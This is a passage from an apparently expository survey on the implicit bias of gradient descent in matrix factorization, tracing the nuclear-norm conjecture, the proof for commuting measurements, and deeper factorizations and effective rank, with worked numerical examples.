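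The near-homogeneity condition covers ResNets and DenseNets without batch normalization, and networks with GELU or SwiGLU activations. It excludes normalization layers and softmax, because their outputs are bounded, so it also excludes standard transformers, which use softmax in attention. The paper has a proof that training reaches the required loss for only one case, a two-layer Leaky ReLU network with skip connections that starts from zero on symmetric, separable data. For other networks, the theorem guarantees that weights with the required loss exist if the homogenization can separate the data, but not that training finds them.

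The network also determines the norm in matrix factorization. Gunasekar and colleagues studied linear classifiers whose weight matrix is a product UUᵀ, trained by gradient descent on U with the exponential loss. They assumed that the loss goes to zero and that both U and the gradients converge in direction. For almost every dataset that such a classifier can separate, the limit is then a KKT point of the problem that minimizes the squared Frobenius norm of U subject to a score of at least 1 on every example. A global minimum of this problem gives the matrix UUᵀ with the smallest nuclear norm that meets the same constraint. The result holds for any full-rank starting point and any finite step sizes, whereas the 2017 conjecture for squared error needs both the starting weights and the steps to be infinitely small.

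## 2017: the nuclear-norm conjecture and the case that was proved

In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on a factorized matrix with squared error, started close to zero, converges to the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this for the case where the measurement matrices commute, meaning that AB = BA for any two of them, A and B.

### Matrix sensing with no limit on the rank

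Matrix sensing means recovering an unknown matrix X from linear measurements. Each measurement multiplies the entries of X by the corresponding entries of a known matrix Aᵢ and adds the products. This sum is written ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩, so the data are m equations ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ = yᵢ. Matrix completion is the special case in which each measurement reveals a single entry of X.

Gunasekar and colleagues took X to be an n × n positive semidefinite matrix and the Aᵢ to be symmetric. They wrote X = UUᵀ and ran gradient descent on the entries of U, with the loss

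f(U) = Σ (⟨Aᵢ, UUᵀ⟩ − yᵢ)².

If U has d columns, the rank of UUᵀ is at most d. The paper focuses mainly on d = n, where every positive semidefinite matrix can be written as UUᵀ, so the factorization doesn't limit the rank. Any preference for low rank must then come from training.

The restriction to positive semidefinite matrices loses little generality, because any rectangular matrix can be a block of a larger positive semidefinite one. The conjecture therefore also covers products UVᵀ in which both factors are trained.

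With few measurements, a perfect fit can be useless. If the known entries are all off the diagonal, we can fill in the other off-diagonal entries however we like and make the diagonal large enough to keep the matrix positive semidefinite.

### Why the nuclear norm was a natural guess

Minimizing the nuclear norm was already a standard way to find low-rank matrices. Recht and colleagues had shown that this works if the measurements have a restricted isometry property, meaning that they roughly preserve the Frobenius norm of every low-rank matrix. For a p × q matrix of rank r, on the order of r(p + q) log(pq) random measurements are enough with high probability, and fewer were enough in their experiments.

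The rank of a diagonal matrix is the number of nonzero entries on its diagonal, and its nuclear norm is the sum of their absolute values. Minimizing the nuclear norm therefore extends to matrices the older ℓ₁ method for finding sparse vectors, which have few nonzero entries.

The guess also resembles the minimum-norm theorem for linear models, because the fit with the smallest nuclear norm is also the one with the smallest U. But the proof of that theorem does not carry over, because UUᵀ is quadratic in U.

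### Experiments with 50 × 50 matrices

Gunasekar and colleagues generated a 50 × 50 matrix, measured it with random matrices and tried to reconstruct it by gradient descent on U. They used three settings, all with r = 2:

- a matrix of rank 2, with m = 3nr = 300 measurements
- a matrix whose k-th singular value was proportional to 1/k^1.5, also with 300 measurements
- a case with only m = nr/4 = 25 measurements, too few for reconstruction

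A symmetric 50 × 50 matrix has 1,275 distinct entries, so even 300 equations leave 975 dimensions of symmetric solutions. Gradient descent on U still reconstructed the matrix well in the first two settings, even with a full-size U, if it started close to zero and took small steps. Gradient descent on X also fitted the measurements, but its reconstructions were poor.

The result depended on the starting point as well as the factorization. For d below 50, the researchers also started U from the singular value decomposition of the poor solution, and gradient descent reached a different perfect fit that did not reconstruct the matrix well.

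With a starting norm of 10⁻⁴ for U and a step size of 10⁻³, the nuclear norm of the result was almost the smallest possible. Gradient descent's preference for a low nuclear norm also appeared with 25 measurements, so it did not depend on successful reconstruction. Larger starting norms and step sizes led to other solutions, which is why the conjecture is about the limit where both go to zero.

*Compressive Sensing* (2026) reports a similar test on 20 × 20 matrices of rank 2, but describes the expected bias as a preference for low rank and does not link it to the nuclear norm.

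### The exact statement

Let X∞(αX₀) be the matrix that gradient flow on U reaches when UUᵀ starts at αX₀. The conjecture is:

For any full-rank X₀, if X̂ = lim X∞(αX₀) as α → 0 exists and satisfies ⟨Aᵢ, X̂⟩ = yᵢ for every i, then X̂ has the smallest nuclear norm among all positive semidefinite matrices that satisfy these equations.

We can describe the start by X₀ instead of U because the path of X depends only on X. Let rᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ − yᵢ be the current errors, and let R = Σ rᵢAᵢ. Apart from a constant factor in the speed, gradient flow on U is dU/dt = −RU, which gives

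dX/dt = −RX − XR.

Gradient flow on X itself would instead be dX/dt = −R, which leads to the fit with the smallest Frobenius norm.

X must start at full rank because the flow cannot change its rank in finite time. If X started at rank 1, it would stay at rank 1, even if no rank-1 matrix fits the data. A full-rank X stays full rank throughout training and can reach lower rank only in the limit.

The premise that X̂ fits the data usually holds. Gunasekar and colleagues cite earlier results that gradient flow converges to a local minimum from almost every starting point, and that every local minimum is global when U is square. The conjecture makes no assumption about where the data came from, so there need not be a low-rank matrix to recover.

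### The smallest sum in a diagonal example

The earlier equation x₁ + 2x₂ = 5 with xᵢ = uᵢ² is a matrix sensing problem. The single measurement matrix has 1 and 2 on its diagonal, and X has x₁ and x₂ on its diagonal. If X starts diagonal, it stays diagonal, and its nuclear norm is x₁ + x₂.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ both start at α. (When this example first appeared, α was the starting value of u, so α = 0.01 now corresponds to 0.1 there.) As in the mirror-flow calculation, the logarithm of x₂ changes twice as fast as that of x₁, so

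x₂/α = (x₁/α)².

Substituting this into x₁ + 2x₂ = 5 gives 2x₁² + αx₁ − 5α = 0, whose positive solution is x₁ = (√(α² + 40α) − α)/4.

| Start α | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.351 | 1.825 | 3.175 |
| 10⁻² | 0.156 | 2.422 | 2.578 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.016 | 2.492 | 2.508 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.002 | 2.499 | 2.501 |
| Limit | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The limit has the smallest sum of any fit without negative entries. Plain gradient descent's solution, (1, 2), has a sum of 3, and starting at α = 1 gives an even larger sum, so writing the weights as squares helps only if the start is small.

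The example also shows why the conjecture multiplies one fixed matrix by α. Suppose x₁ starts at α but x₂ starts at α². The rule for the logarithms then gives x₂ = x₁². Training ends at (1.35, 1.82) however small α is, because the larger starting value of x₁ exactly offsets the faster growth of x₂.

### The proof for commuting measurements

Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute, with a start at a multiple of the identity matrix, X = αI.

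First, we can solve for the path. Let sᵢ be minus the integral of the error rᵢ over time, and let S = Σ sᵢAᵢ. The solution is

X = e^S · αI · e^S = αe^(2S),

where e^S is the matrix exponential I + S + S²/2 + S³/6 + … . To check this, differentiate it. The derivative of e^S is (dS/dt)e^S if S commutes with dS/dt, and it does, because both are combinations of the Aᵢ. Since dS/dt = −R, the result is the equation for dX/dt above.

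Second, symmetric matrices that commute share a set of perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ. These are also eigenvectors of S and X at all times, so only the eigenvalues change. If S has eigenvalue σₖ on vₖ, then X has eigenvalue λₖ = αe^(2σₖ).

Third, we rescale. Let νᵢ = 2sᵢ/log(1/α), with sᵢ taken at the end of training, and let aₖ be the eigenvalue of N = Σ νᵢAᵢ on vₖ. Then

λₖ = α^(1 − aₖ).

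Let α go to zero. If λₖ approaches a positive number, aₖ must approach 1, since otherwise the power of α would go to zero or infinity. If λₖ approaches zero, aₖ must be below 1 once α is small enough.

These are the KKT conditions, with multipliers νᵢ, for minimizing the trace over positive semidefinite matrices that fit the data. They require that N has no eigenvalue above 1 and that X̂ is zero on every eigenvector of N whose eigenvalue is below 1.

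To show that they are sufficient, we compare X̂ with any other positive semidefinite matrix Z that fits the data. Since both matrices give the same measurements, ⟨N, X̂⟩ = ⟨N, Z⟩. As α goes to zero, the left side approaches the trace of X̂, because aₖ approaches 1 wherever X̂ has a positive eigenvalue. The right side is at most the trace of Z in the limit, because no aₖ stays above 1. The trace of a positive semidefinite matrix is its nuclear norm, so the nuclear norm of X̂ is no larger than that of Z.

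In the diagonal example, a₂ approaches 1. The first measurement coefficient is half the second, so a₁ approaches ½. The formula then implies that x₁ shrinks like √α, and in the table it falls by about a factor of 10 whenever α falls by a factor of 100.

The proof depends only on the path having this form and ending at a perfect fit, not on the values of the errors. The result therefore also holds for some other losses, and for training on only some of the measurements at each moment, as long as the steps are infinitely small.

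Gunasekar and colleagues assumed that training converges. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved convergence for a class of linear regression models that includes the diagonal case. It also showed that gradient flow in these models is a mirror flow, with a potential that depends on the parameterization and the starting point but not on the loss.

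### Diagonal networks with more layers and finite steps

A diagonal linear network with L layers multiplies each input by a product of L trained numbers. The model xᵢ = uᵢ² is the two-layer case with both numbers equal. Writing xᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² also allows negative weights. Gradient flow on this model approaches the fit with the smallest ℓ₁ norm as the initial values of uᵢ and vᵢ shrink to zero.

With three or more layers, the relative sizes of the starting weights affect the answer even in the limit. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* that gradient flow then minimizes a weighted sum of the |xᵢ|. The coefficients in this sum depend on the direction of the starting weights and can differ between positive and negative values of the same xᵢ.

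They explain the weights by comparing how long each xᵢ takes to reach a noticeable size while all of them are tiny. This time is a distance, which depends on how the factors of xᵢ start, divided by a speed, which depends on how strongly its input correlates with the correct answers. The first xᵢ to reach a noticeable size grows until it has reduced the loss as far as it can, and then the wait for the next one begins. A smaller start lengthens the waits but not the periods of fitting.

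For example, let xᵢ = uᵢ³ in the equation x₁ + 2x₂ = 5, and start u₁ at 3s and u₂ at s, with s close to zero. The distances are in the ratio 1/3 to 1 and the speeds 1 to 2, so the times are in the ratio 1/3 to 1/2. The first weight therefore arrives first and fits the equation by itself. The limit is (5, 0), which minimizes x₁/3 + x₂ but has twice the smallest possible sum. With two layers, the same starting ratio still leads to (0, 2.5).

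Practical training also takes finite steps. In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) proved that for diagonal networks of any depth whose layers all start with the same weights, gradient descent ends exactly where gradient flow would end from a slightly different start. On a suitable scale, the two starts differ by at most a constant times the largest step size. The same holds for stochastic gradient descent with probability 1.

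The two-layer example shows where the shift comes from. If one step multiplies u₁ by 1.1, it multiplies u₂ by 1.2, so x₁ grows by a factor of 1.21 and x₂ by 1.44. Under gradient flow, x₂ would grow by 1.21² ≈ 1.46, so the second weight falls slightly behind at every step. With the loss ½(x₁ + 2x₂ − 5)², a step size of 0.01 and α = 0.01, gradient descent ends near (0.17, 2.41), compared with (0.16, 2.42) for gradient flow.

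According to Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, earlier bounds for deep diagonal networks needed exponentially small steps or allowed exponentially large errors. They give an explicit limit on the step size, but it is stricter than necessary, since training in their experiments also converged with larger steps. In one run with a step size of 0.005, gradient descent used 20 measurements to find a vector with 100 entries, of which three were nonzero.

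### Why the proof stops when measurements do not commute

Requiring the measurements to commute is a severe restriction. In matrix completion, two measurements fail to commute whenever they reveal different entries in the same row. The theorem therefore covers only problems with at most one known entry per row, which excludes even the earlier 2 × 2 example, where the first row is known to be (1, 2).

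Without commutation, the path formula fails because the order of the errors matters. Let A have a single 1 in the top left corner, and let B have 1s in the two off-diagonal positions. A push by A replaces X with e^A X e^A, and a push by B does the same with e^B. Starting from the identity matrix, a push by A followed by a push by B gives

rows (19.0, 15.2) and (15.2, 12.6).

The same pushes in the opposite order give

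rows (27.8, 9.9) and (9.9, 3.8).

The totals sᵢ are the same both times, and the formula αe^(2S) would give a third matrix. So the totals no longer determine which matrix training ends at, and the proof cannot use them as multipliers in the KKT conditions.

Gunasekar and colleagues describe this geometrically. In the commuting case, the path stays on the manifold of matrices of the form e^S X₀ e^S. Every perfect fit that training reaches on this manifold has the smallest nuclear norm in the limit α → 0. When the measurements do not commute, the path can leave the manifold. Small pushes by A, B, −A and −B, in that order, sum to zero but move X in a new direction. Repeating such loops, even with only two measurement matrices, can generally bring X close to any positive semidefinite matrix.

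Gradient flow may not take such a path, however. Each loop of pushes of size ε moves X by only about ε², so moving it substantially would take about 1/ε² loops, and the errors would have to change sign extremely often. Gunasekar and colleagues expected the actual errors to change smoothly, making the sideways movement negligible as α went to zero. Their numerical checks were consistent with this, but they did not prove it.

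A related algorithm avoids the problem by setting X = e^W and letting W follow dW/dt = −R, starting from X = αI. This is a mirror flow. W − (log α)I is always a combination of the Aᵢ, whether or not they commute, and the KKT argument therefore works for any measurements as long as training reaches a perfect fit. For commuting measurements, this flow follows the same path as gradient flow on U, but at a different speed.

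The two flows differ for general measurements. *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows* (2026) compares them numerically from the same starting point. Both favour low rank, but the factorized flow stays longer near each intermediate solution and then leaves it more abruptly. For the conjecture to be true, gradient flow on U would still have to end at a matrix with the smallest nuclear norm.

### Numerical tests outside the proved case

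*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) describes the conjecture as the theorem for commuting measurement matrices without the commuting condition. The evidence for removing that condition was numerical. Random measurement matrices almost never commute, so the 50 × 50 experiments tested the unproved case.

Gunasekar and colleagues also tested matrix completion, with known entries chosen either uniformly or from a power law that concentrates them in part of the matrix. To check that finite steps were not responsible for the results, they approximated gradient flow in three ways, using gradient descent with small steps, a standard solver for differential equations, and multiplication of X by matrix exponentials at each step. The results followed the same pattern as before.

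They also searched systematically for counterexamples among 3 × 3 positive semidefinite matrices with four known entries. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six distinct entries, and they tried ten values between −1 and 1 for each known entry. This gave 150,000 problems, from which they removed those with no positive semidefinite solution. Four known entries in three rows must include two in the same row, so none of these problems met the commuting condition. Most solutions from random starts of norm 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵ had a nearly minimal nuclear norm, and the largest deviations were small enough to be numerical error. The agreement was worse from starts of norm 1.

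The search was thorough for its scale, but it covered only one matrix size and one number of known entries. It could have missed a counterexample that requires a larger matrix or a special relation between the known entries.

The test on real data used MovieLens 100k, a set of about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users.

| Solution | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |
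| Gradient descent on the factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on the matrix itself | 20,912 | 1.000 |

Gradient descent on the factors found a solution whose nuclear norm was within 6 percent of the minimum. That solution also had a lower test error than the one that minimized the nuclear norm, so the nuclear norm alone did not explain how well it predicted. These results are weak evidence against the conjecture because, with a step size of 0.01, the run only roughly approximated gradient flow.

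Some of the simulations also showed a visible gap between the nuclear norm that training reached and the smallest possible one, even from a starting norm of 10⁻⁴. Gunasekar and colleagues suggested that the starting norm was still too large, that the approximation of gradient flow was inaccurate, or that the conjecture needed weakening.

The commuting case shows that the first explanation was reasonable. Consider the equation 0.9x₁ + x₂ = 1 with xᵢ = uᵢ², where the theorem guarantees the limit (0, 1). The coefficients are nearly equal, so the final x₁ shrinks only like α^0.1. If u₁ and u₂ start at 10⁻⁴, so that α is 10⁻⁸, training still ends near (0.14, 0.87). The sum is only 1.4 percent above its minimum of 1, although x₁ is far from zero. A gap in the nuclear norm can therefore persist at very small initializations even when the conjecture is true, and a small gap does not show that training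 is close to the predicted matrix.

Gunasekar and colleagues still believed that the conjecture held, "perhaps with some additional technical conditions or corrections". *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) argued against describing this bias by any norm, and Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) refuted the conjecture with counterexamples in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*.

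## 2018–2019: deeper factorizations and the first evidence against the conjecture

The first major theorem after the conjecture seemed to confirm it. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (Li, Ma and Zhang, 2017) proved that gradient descent on U, started close to zero, recovers a hidden low-rank matrix from enough random measurements, even though such measurements almost never commute. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Cohen, Hu and Luo, 2019) then studied problems with less data and found that training ended at matrices with a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank (a continuous stand-in for rank) than the nuclear-norm minimizer.

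### Recovery from random measurements

Li and colleagues assume the restricted isometry property. A set of m measurement matrices has this property for rank r, with constant δ, if every matrix X of rank at most r satisfies

(1 − δ)‖X‖² ≤ (1/m) Σ ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖X‖²,

where ‖X‖ is the Frobenius norm. With fewer measurements than unknown entries, some nonzero matrices give zero on every measurement. When δ is below 1, the property requires all of them to have rank above r.

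The theorem concerns a hidden positive semidefinite d × d matrix X* of rank r, scaled so that its largest eigenvalue is 1. The ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest nonzero eigenvalue is κ. The measurements must have the property for rank 4r, with δ below a small constant divided by κ³√r log² d. For fixed κ, about dr² random Gaussian measurements are enough, up to logarithmic factors. U is a full d × d matrix that starts at α times an orthogonal matrix.

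If α and the step size η are small enough, then after roughly (κ/η) log(d/α) steps the squared Frobenius distance between UUᵀ and X* is at most a constant times α√d/κ². With α = 1/d⁵, for example, the squared distance falls to the order of d^(−4.5). The guarantee holds for a limited number of steps, which grows like 1/√α as α shrinks. Unlike the conjecture, the theorem covers finite steps and a finite starting size.

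The proof idea is easiest to see with infinitely many Gaussian measurements. A step on U is then

new U = U + ηX*U − ηUUᵀU.

The term ηX*U makes U grow only in directions where X* is nonzero. In all other directions only the shrinking term acts, so the small starting values stay small and UUᵀ remains close to a matrix of rank at most r. With finitely many measurements, the restricted isometry property keeps the actual steps close to these ideal ones as long as UUᵀ is nearly low-rank. The proof shows that UUᵀ gets close to X* before the deviations add up.

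Li and colleagues show that, for a hidden matrix of rank 1, the useful part of U grows by a factor of at least 1 + η/3 per step while it is small. The unwanted part grows by a factor of at most 1 + 2ηδ per step, plus some leakage from the useful part. With δ = 0.01, the useful part can grow a thousandfold while the unwanted part, ignoring leakage, grows by about 50 percent. Even with leakage, the unwanted part stays below 9δ during this phase.

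This argument tracks the rank of U rather than the nuclear norm of UUᵀ. The commuting proof used a manifold that depends on the measurement matrices but not on the measured values. Li and colleagues could not find such a manifold for random measurements, so they worked with the set of nearly low-rank matrices instead.

### Why the theorem fits both hypotheses

Li and colleagues presented their result as resolving the conjecture under the restricted isometry property, because X* then has the smallest nuclear norm of any fit. But it also has the lowest rank, so a proof that gradient descent reaches X* cannot show whether gradient descent prefers a low nuclear norm or a low rank.

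Recht and colleagues had proved both facts in 2007. Suppose two different matrices of rank at most r fit the data. Their difference has rank at most 2r, and every measurement of it is zero. This is impossible if the property holds for rank 2r with a constant below 1, so X* is the only matrix of rank at most r that fits the data.

For the nuclear norm, their theorem needs the property for rank 5r with a constant below 1/10, where they define the constant with norms instead of squared norms. If X* + R also fits the measurements and has no larger nuclear norm than X*, then a part of R with rank at most 2r has at least half of R's nuclear norm. This makes R close enough to low-rank that a nonzero R would give at least one nonzero measurement. But X* and X* + R have the same measurements, so every measurement of R is zero, and R must be zero.

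The two hypotheses make different predictions only when there are too few measurements for the nuclear norm to identify the hidden matrix. An m × n matrix of rank r has r(m + n − r) degrees of freedom, and Recht and colleagues report that two to four times as many measurements are enough to recover it in many practical problems. For a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5, this means 1,950 to 3,900 measurements, so an experiment with more than that probably couldn't distinguish the hypotheses.

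### Problems with only one fit

The evidence is weaker still when only one positive semidefinite matrix fits the data. Suppose a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix has trace 5 and both off-diagonal entries are 2.5. This gives two equations for three unknowns. A positive semidefinite matrix must also satisfy x₁₁x₂₂ ≥ 2.5² = 6.25, but two numbers that add up to 5 have a product of at most 6.25, with equality only when both are 2.5. The only positive semidefinite fit is therefore the rank-1 matrix with 2.5 in every position. Any algorithm that fits the data with a matrix of the form UUᵀ must find it, whatever the algorithm's implicit bias.

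Geyer, Kyrillidis and Kalev (2018) used the same idea for larger matrices in *Implicit regularization and solution uniqueness in over-parameterized matrix sensing*. If some weighted sum of the measurement matrices is positive definite (symmetric with only positive eigenvalues), a change of coordinates turns that sum into the identity. The data then determine the trace in the new coordinates, so every positive semidefinite fit has the same nuclear norm there. If the fit with the smallest such norm is unique, it must be the only positive semidefinite fit. Geyer and colleagues argued that enough random positive definite measurements satisfy both conditions.

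They also tested measurements from quantum physics that their theorem does not cover. The largest test used only 1,536 measurements to recover a 128 × 128 matrix of rank 1, which has 16,384 entries. Minimizing the nuclear norm, minimizing the Frobenius norm and simply fitting the data with a positive semidefinite matrix all came within 0.1 percent of the true matrix. Roddenberry, Segarra and Kyrillidis (2020), in *Rank-One Measurements of Low-Rank PSD Matrices Have Small Feasible Sets*, proved uniqueness of the positive semidefinite fit for measurement matrices of rank 1, and credited Kabanava and colleagues with a stronger version from 2016.

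But uniqueness does not explain all the early evidence. In the 50 × 50 experiments of Gunasekar and colleagues, gradient descent on U reached a different and much worse fit when started from another point, so several positive semidefinite matrices must have fitted the data.

### The commuting proof at any depth

Arora and colleagues studied deep matrix factorization, which writes the matrix as a product W = W_N ⋯ W₂W₁ and runs gradient descent on all N factors, where N is the depth. The original conjecture is about depth 2. The factors are large enough that W can have any rank.

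Their first result extends the commuting theorem to every depth, under the same conditions and with each factor starting at αI. The proof differs from the depth-2 proof mainly in the formula for the eigenvalues. For N ≥ 3, the final eigenvalue on the k-th shared eigenvector is

λₖ = α^N (1 − aₖ)^(−N/(N − 2)),

where aₖ is an eigenvalue of a weighted sum of the measurement matrices and is always below 1. As α goes to zero, λₖ can stay positive only if aₖ approaches 1. This is the same condition as at depth 2, so the rest of the argument carries over.

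If dropping the commuting condition were justified at depth 2, the same reasoning would suggest that gradient descent minimizes the nuclear norm at every depth. Arora and colleagues doubted this because, in their experiments, factorizations of depth 3 and 4 reconstructed low-rank matrices much more accurately than those of depth 2 when few entries were known.

### Why Schatten quasi-norms do not explain the effect of depth

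One might guess that deeper factorizations minimize something closer to the rank than the nuclear norm is, and the natural candidates are the Schatten quasi-norms. For p between 0 and 1, minimizing the Schatten-p quasi-norm means minimizing the sum of the pth powers of the singular values. This sum is the nuclear norm at p = 1 and approaches the rank as p goes to zero, because every positive number raised to the power 0 is 1. One reason to expect p = 2/N at depth N is that if N numbers have the product σ, the smallest possible sum of their squares is Nσ^(2/N).

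Arora and colleagues ruled out this guess with a problem that meets the conditions of their theorem. In the 3 × 3 case, the first two diagonal entries must be equal and the third must be smaller by 1. Gradient flow from αI keeps the matrix diagonal and approaches a fit with diagonal entries 1, 1 and 0. Placing a number ε between 0 and 1 in the two off-diagonal positions that link the first two rows and columns gives another fit, with singular values 1 + ε, 1 − ε and 0. The nuclear norm remains 2, but the sum of the square roots falls from 2 to 1.93 at ε = 0.5. The same happens for every p below 1 and for arbitrarily small ε, so the limit of training is not even a local minimum of any of these quasi-norms.

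The example also counts against the idea that gradient descent simply minimizes rank. At ε = 1 the matrix still fits and has rank 1, but gradient flow ends at a matrix of rank 2. However, starting at a multiple of the identity is a special case, because the off-diagonal entries then stay zero in this problem.

### Experiments with few known entries

To test the conjecture where the two hypotheses differ, Arora and colleagues generated random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 and revealed a random subset of their entries, varying the number revealed in steps of 250. For each problem they computed the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that fit the known entries and compared it with the results of gradient descent at depths 2, 3 and 4. They drew the starting weights at random with a standard deviation of 10⁻³ and trained until the loss fell below 10⁻⁶ or they reached a million steps.

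The comparison used the effective rank because gradient descent rarely makes a singular value exactly zero. The effective rank is e raised to the entropy of the singular values after each is divided by their sum. It is 2 for two equal singular values, about 1.75 for singular values of 3 and 1, and about 1.06 for 1 and 0.01. The ordinary rank is 2 in all three cases.

With many known entries, the nuclear-norm minimizer and gradient descent at every depth matched the hidden matrix. With fewer entries, gradient descent reached fits that had a higher nuclear norm and a lower effective rank than the minimizer and were closer to the hidden matrix. The effect was stronger at depth 3 than at depth 2, while depths 3 and 4 were indistinguishable. Replacing the known entries with random Gaussian measurements gave similar results.

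Arora and colleagues checked whether the starting weights or the steps were too large. A smaller step size made no noticeable difference. Reducing the starting weights to a half or a quarter of their size had no visible effect at depths 3 and 4, but strengthened the tendency toward low rank at depth 2.

These checks make the experiments more convincing for deep factorizations than for the original conjecture. At depth 3, the results had apparently settled with the nuclear norm still above its minimum. At depth 2, they were still changing, so the experiments could not show where they would end as the initialization shrank to zero. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, explain why experiments can fail to get close to this limit. Their theorem applies to a two-layer diagonal network with d inputs. If the smallest ℓ₁ norm of any fit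 is 1, it guarantees a result within 10 percent of that norm only when the initialization scale α is below e^(−10d), which is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for ten inputs. They suggest that experiments on matrix factorization may face the same difficulty.

Arora and colleagues also reinterpreted the simulations in which Gunasekar and colleagues had found a nuclear norm above the minimum. They believe that plots of the effective rank would have shown a lower rank in those cases.

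Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024) later found, in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, that the pattern of known entries matters too. They call the data connected if a chain of known entries, each sharing a row or column with the next, joins every pair. In their depth-2 experiments with small random starts, connected data led to the lowest-rank fit. Disconnected data generally led to neither the lowest rank nor the smallest nuclear norm, except when the data formed separate, completely filled blocks, for which training minimized the nuclear norm.

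The 3 × 3 matrix with rows (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?) and (?, ?, 5) has this block pattern. Training found a fit with the smallest nuclear norm but not the lowest possible rank. When Bai and colleagues added the entry 6 in the bottom left corner, the data became connected, and training found a fit with the lowest possible rank, 2, but not the smallest nuclear norm. They explain the difference by showing that gradient flow on disconnected data splits into independent problems, so it cannot fit the blocks jointly to lower the overall rank.

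### How depth changes the growth of singular values

Arora and colleagues explained the effect of depth by working out how each singular value changes during training. The simplest case is a single number σ written as a product of N equal weights, so σ = u^N. Let g be the rate at which the loss would fall if σ increased. The derivative of σ with respect to any one weight is u^(N − 1), so under gradient flow each weight grows at the rate g·u^(N − 1). The N weights together change σ at the rate

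dσ/dt = N · u^(N − 1) · g·u^(N − 1) = N g σ^(2 − 2/N).

The same law holds for each singular value σᵣ of the product matrix:

dσᵣ/dt = N gᵣ σᵣ^(2 − 2/N),

where gᵣ is the rate at which the loss would fall if σᵣ alone increased. The law assumes gradient flow from a balanced start, meaning that Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ = WⱼWⱼᵀ for neighbouring factors. Gradient flow preserves this balance, which makes the factors share their nonzero singular values and line up with one another. Each singular value of W is then a product of N equal numbers, as in the simple case. The singular vectors also rotate, but because their length is fixed, the rotation does not enter the formula. Starts close to zero are approximately balanced.

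At depth 1 the exponent is 0, so a singular value's size does not affect its speed. At greater depths, large singular values move faster than small ones. The third column below compares the speeds at σ = 1 and σ = 0.01 for the same g. The last column gives the size of the slower of two singular values when the faster one reaches 1. Both start at 0.001, and g is always twice as large for the faster one.

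| Depth N | Exponent 2 − 2/N | Speed at 1 relative to speed at 0.01 | Slower value when the faster reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 464 | 0.0060 |
| 4 | 3/2 | 1,000 | 0.0038 |
| Limit of large N | 2 | 10,000 | 0.0020 |

Arora and colleagues derived the relation used for the last column for a single measurement, assuming that the singular vectors have stopped moving. At depth 2, the slower singular value grows like a power of the faster one, but from depth 3 on, it levels off however large the faster one becomes. In the example, it cannot exceed 0.008 at depth 3 or 0.004 at depth 4.

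Their simulations showed the same pattern. They trained factorizations on 2,000 known entries of a rank-5 matrix and on 10,000 film ratings from MovieLens. At depths 2 and 3, singular values stayed near zero for a while and then rose quickly, and the transition was sharper at depth 3.

Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, proved a related result for gradient descent with finite steps when every entry of a symmetric matrix is known. With three or more factors and very small starting values, the time an eigenvalue takes to emerge is roughly inversely proportional to its final size. An eigenvalue of 10 appears about ten times as early as an eigenvalue of 1, and stopping between those times gives a lower-rank matrix. Because only one matrix fits the data perfectly, the result describes the path of training rather than which of several perfect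 fits it reaches.

Chou and colleagues also found that when every factor starts at αI, training recovers only the positive eigenvalues and replaces the negative ones with zero. Starting one factor slightly smaller than the others removes the problem.

The growth law also helps reconcile the theorem for commuting measurements with the effect of depth. Take the equation x₁ + 2x₂ = 5 again, with both variables starting at 10⁻⁴. x₁ ends at about 0.016 if each variable is written as a square, and at about 0.0007 if each is written as a cube. Both end points approach (0, 2.5) as the starting values shrink, but the deeper version is closer for any given small starting value. Woodworth and colleagues likewise found that diagonal networks approach the smallest ℓ₁ norm faster when they are deeper. A difference between depths in an experiment therefore does not prove that their limits differ. Arora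 and colleagues acknowledge that depth 2 might eventually match depths 3 and 4, though only from starting values far smaller than those usual in deep learning.

The law does not determine which solution training reaches in matrix completion, because each gᵣ depends on the whole matrix and on how the singular vectors rotate. *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network* (2025) still lists convergence to low-rank solutions in this setting as an open problem.

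### The rival conjecture

Arora and colleagues concluded that the nuclear norm described training in some settings but not in others. They conjectured that no single norm or quasi-norm could describe the implicit bias of matrix factorization at any depth, and that an explanation might need to account for the whole path of training. Consistent with this, earlier work by Arora and other colleagues had shown that with three or more factors, the product matrix cannot move exactly as it would under gradient descent on the loss plus a penalty.

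*Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) states the conjecture more precisely. Under this version, every norm or quasi-norm has a set of known entries for which small steps and a start close to zero do not ensure that gradient descent converges to the fit that minimizes that norm or quasi-norm. The set may differ from one norm to another, so the conjecture could hold even if no single matrix completion problem is a counterexample for every norm.

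## 2020: a matrix completion problem in which every norm grows without bound

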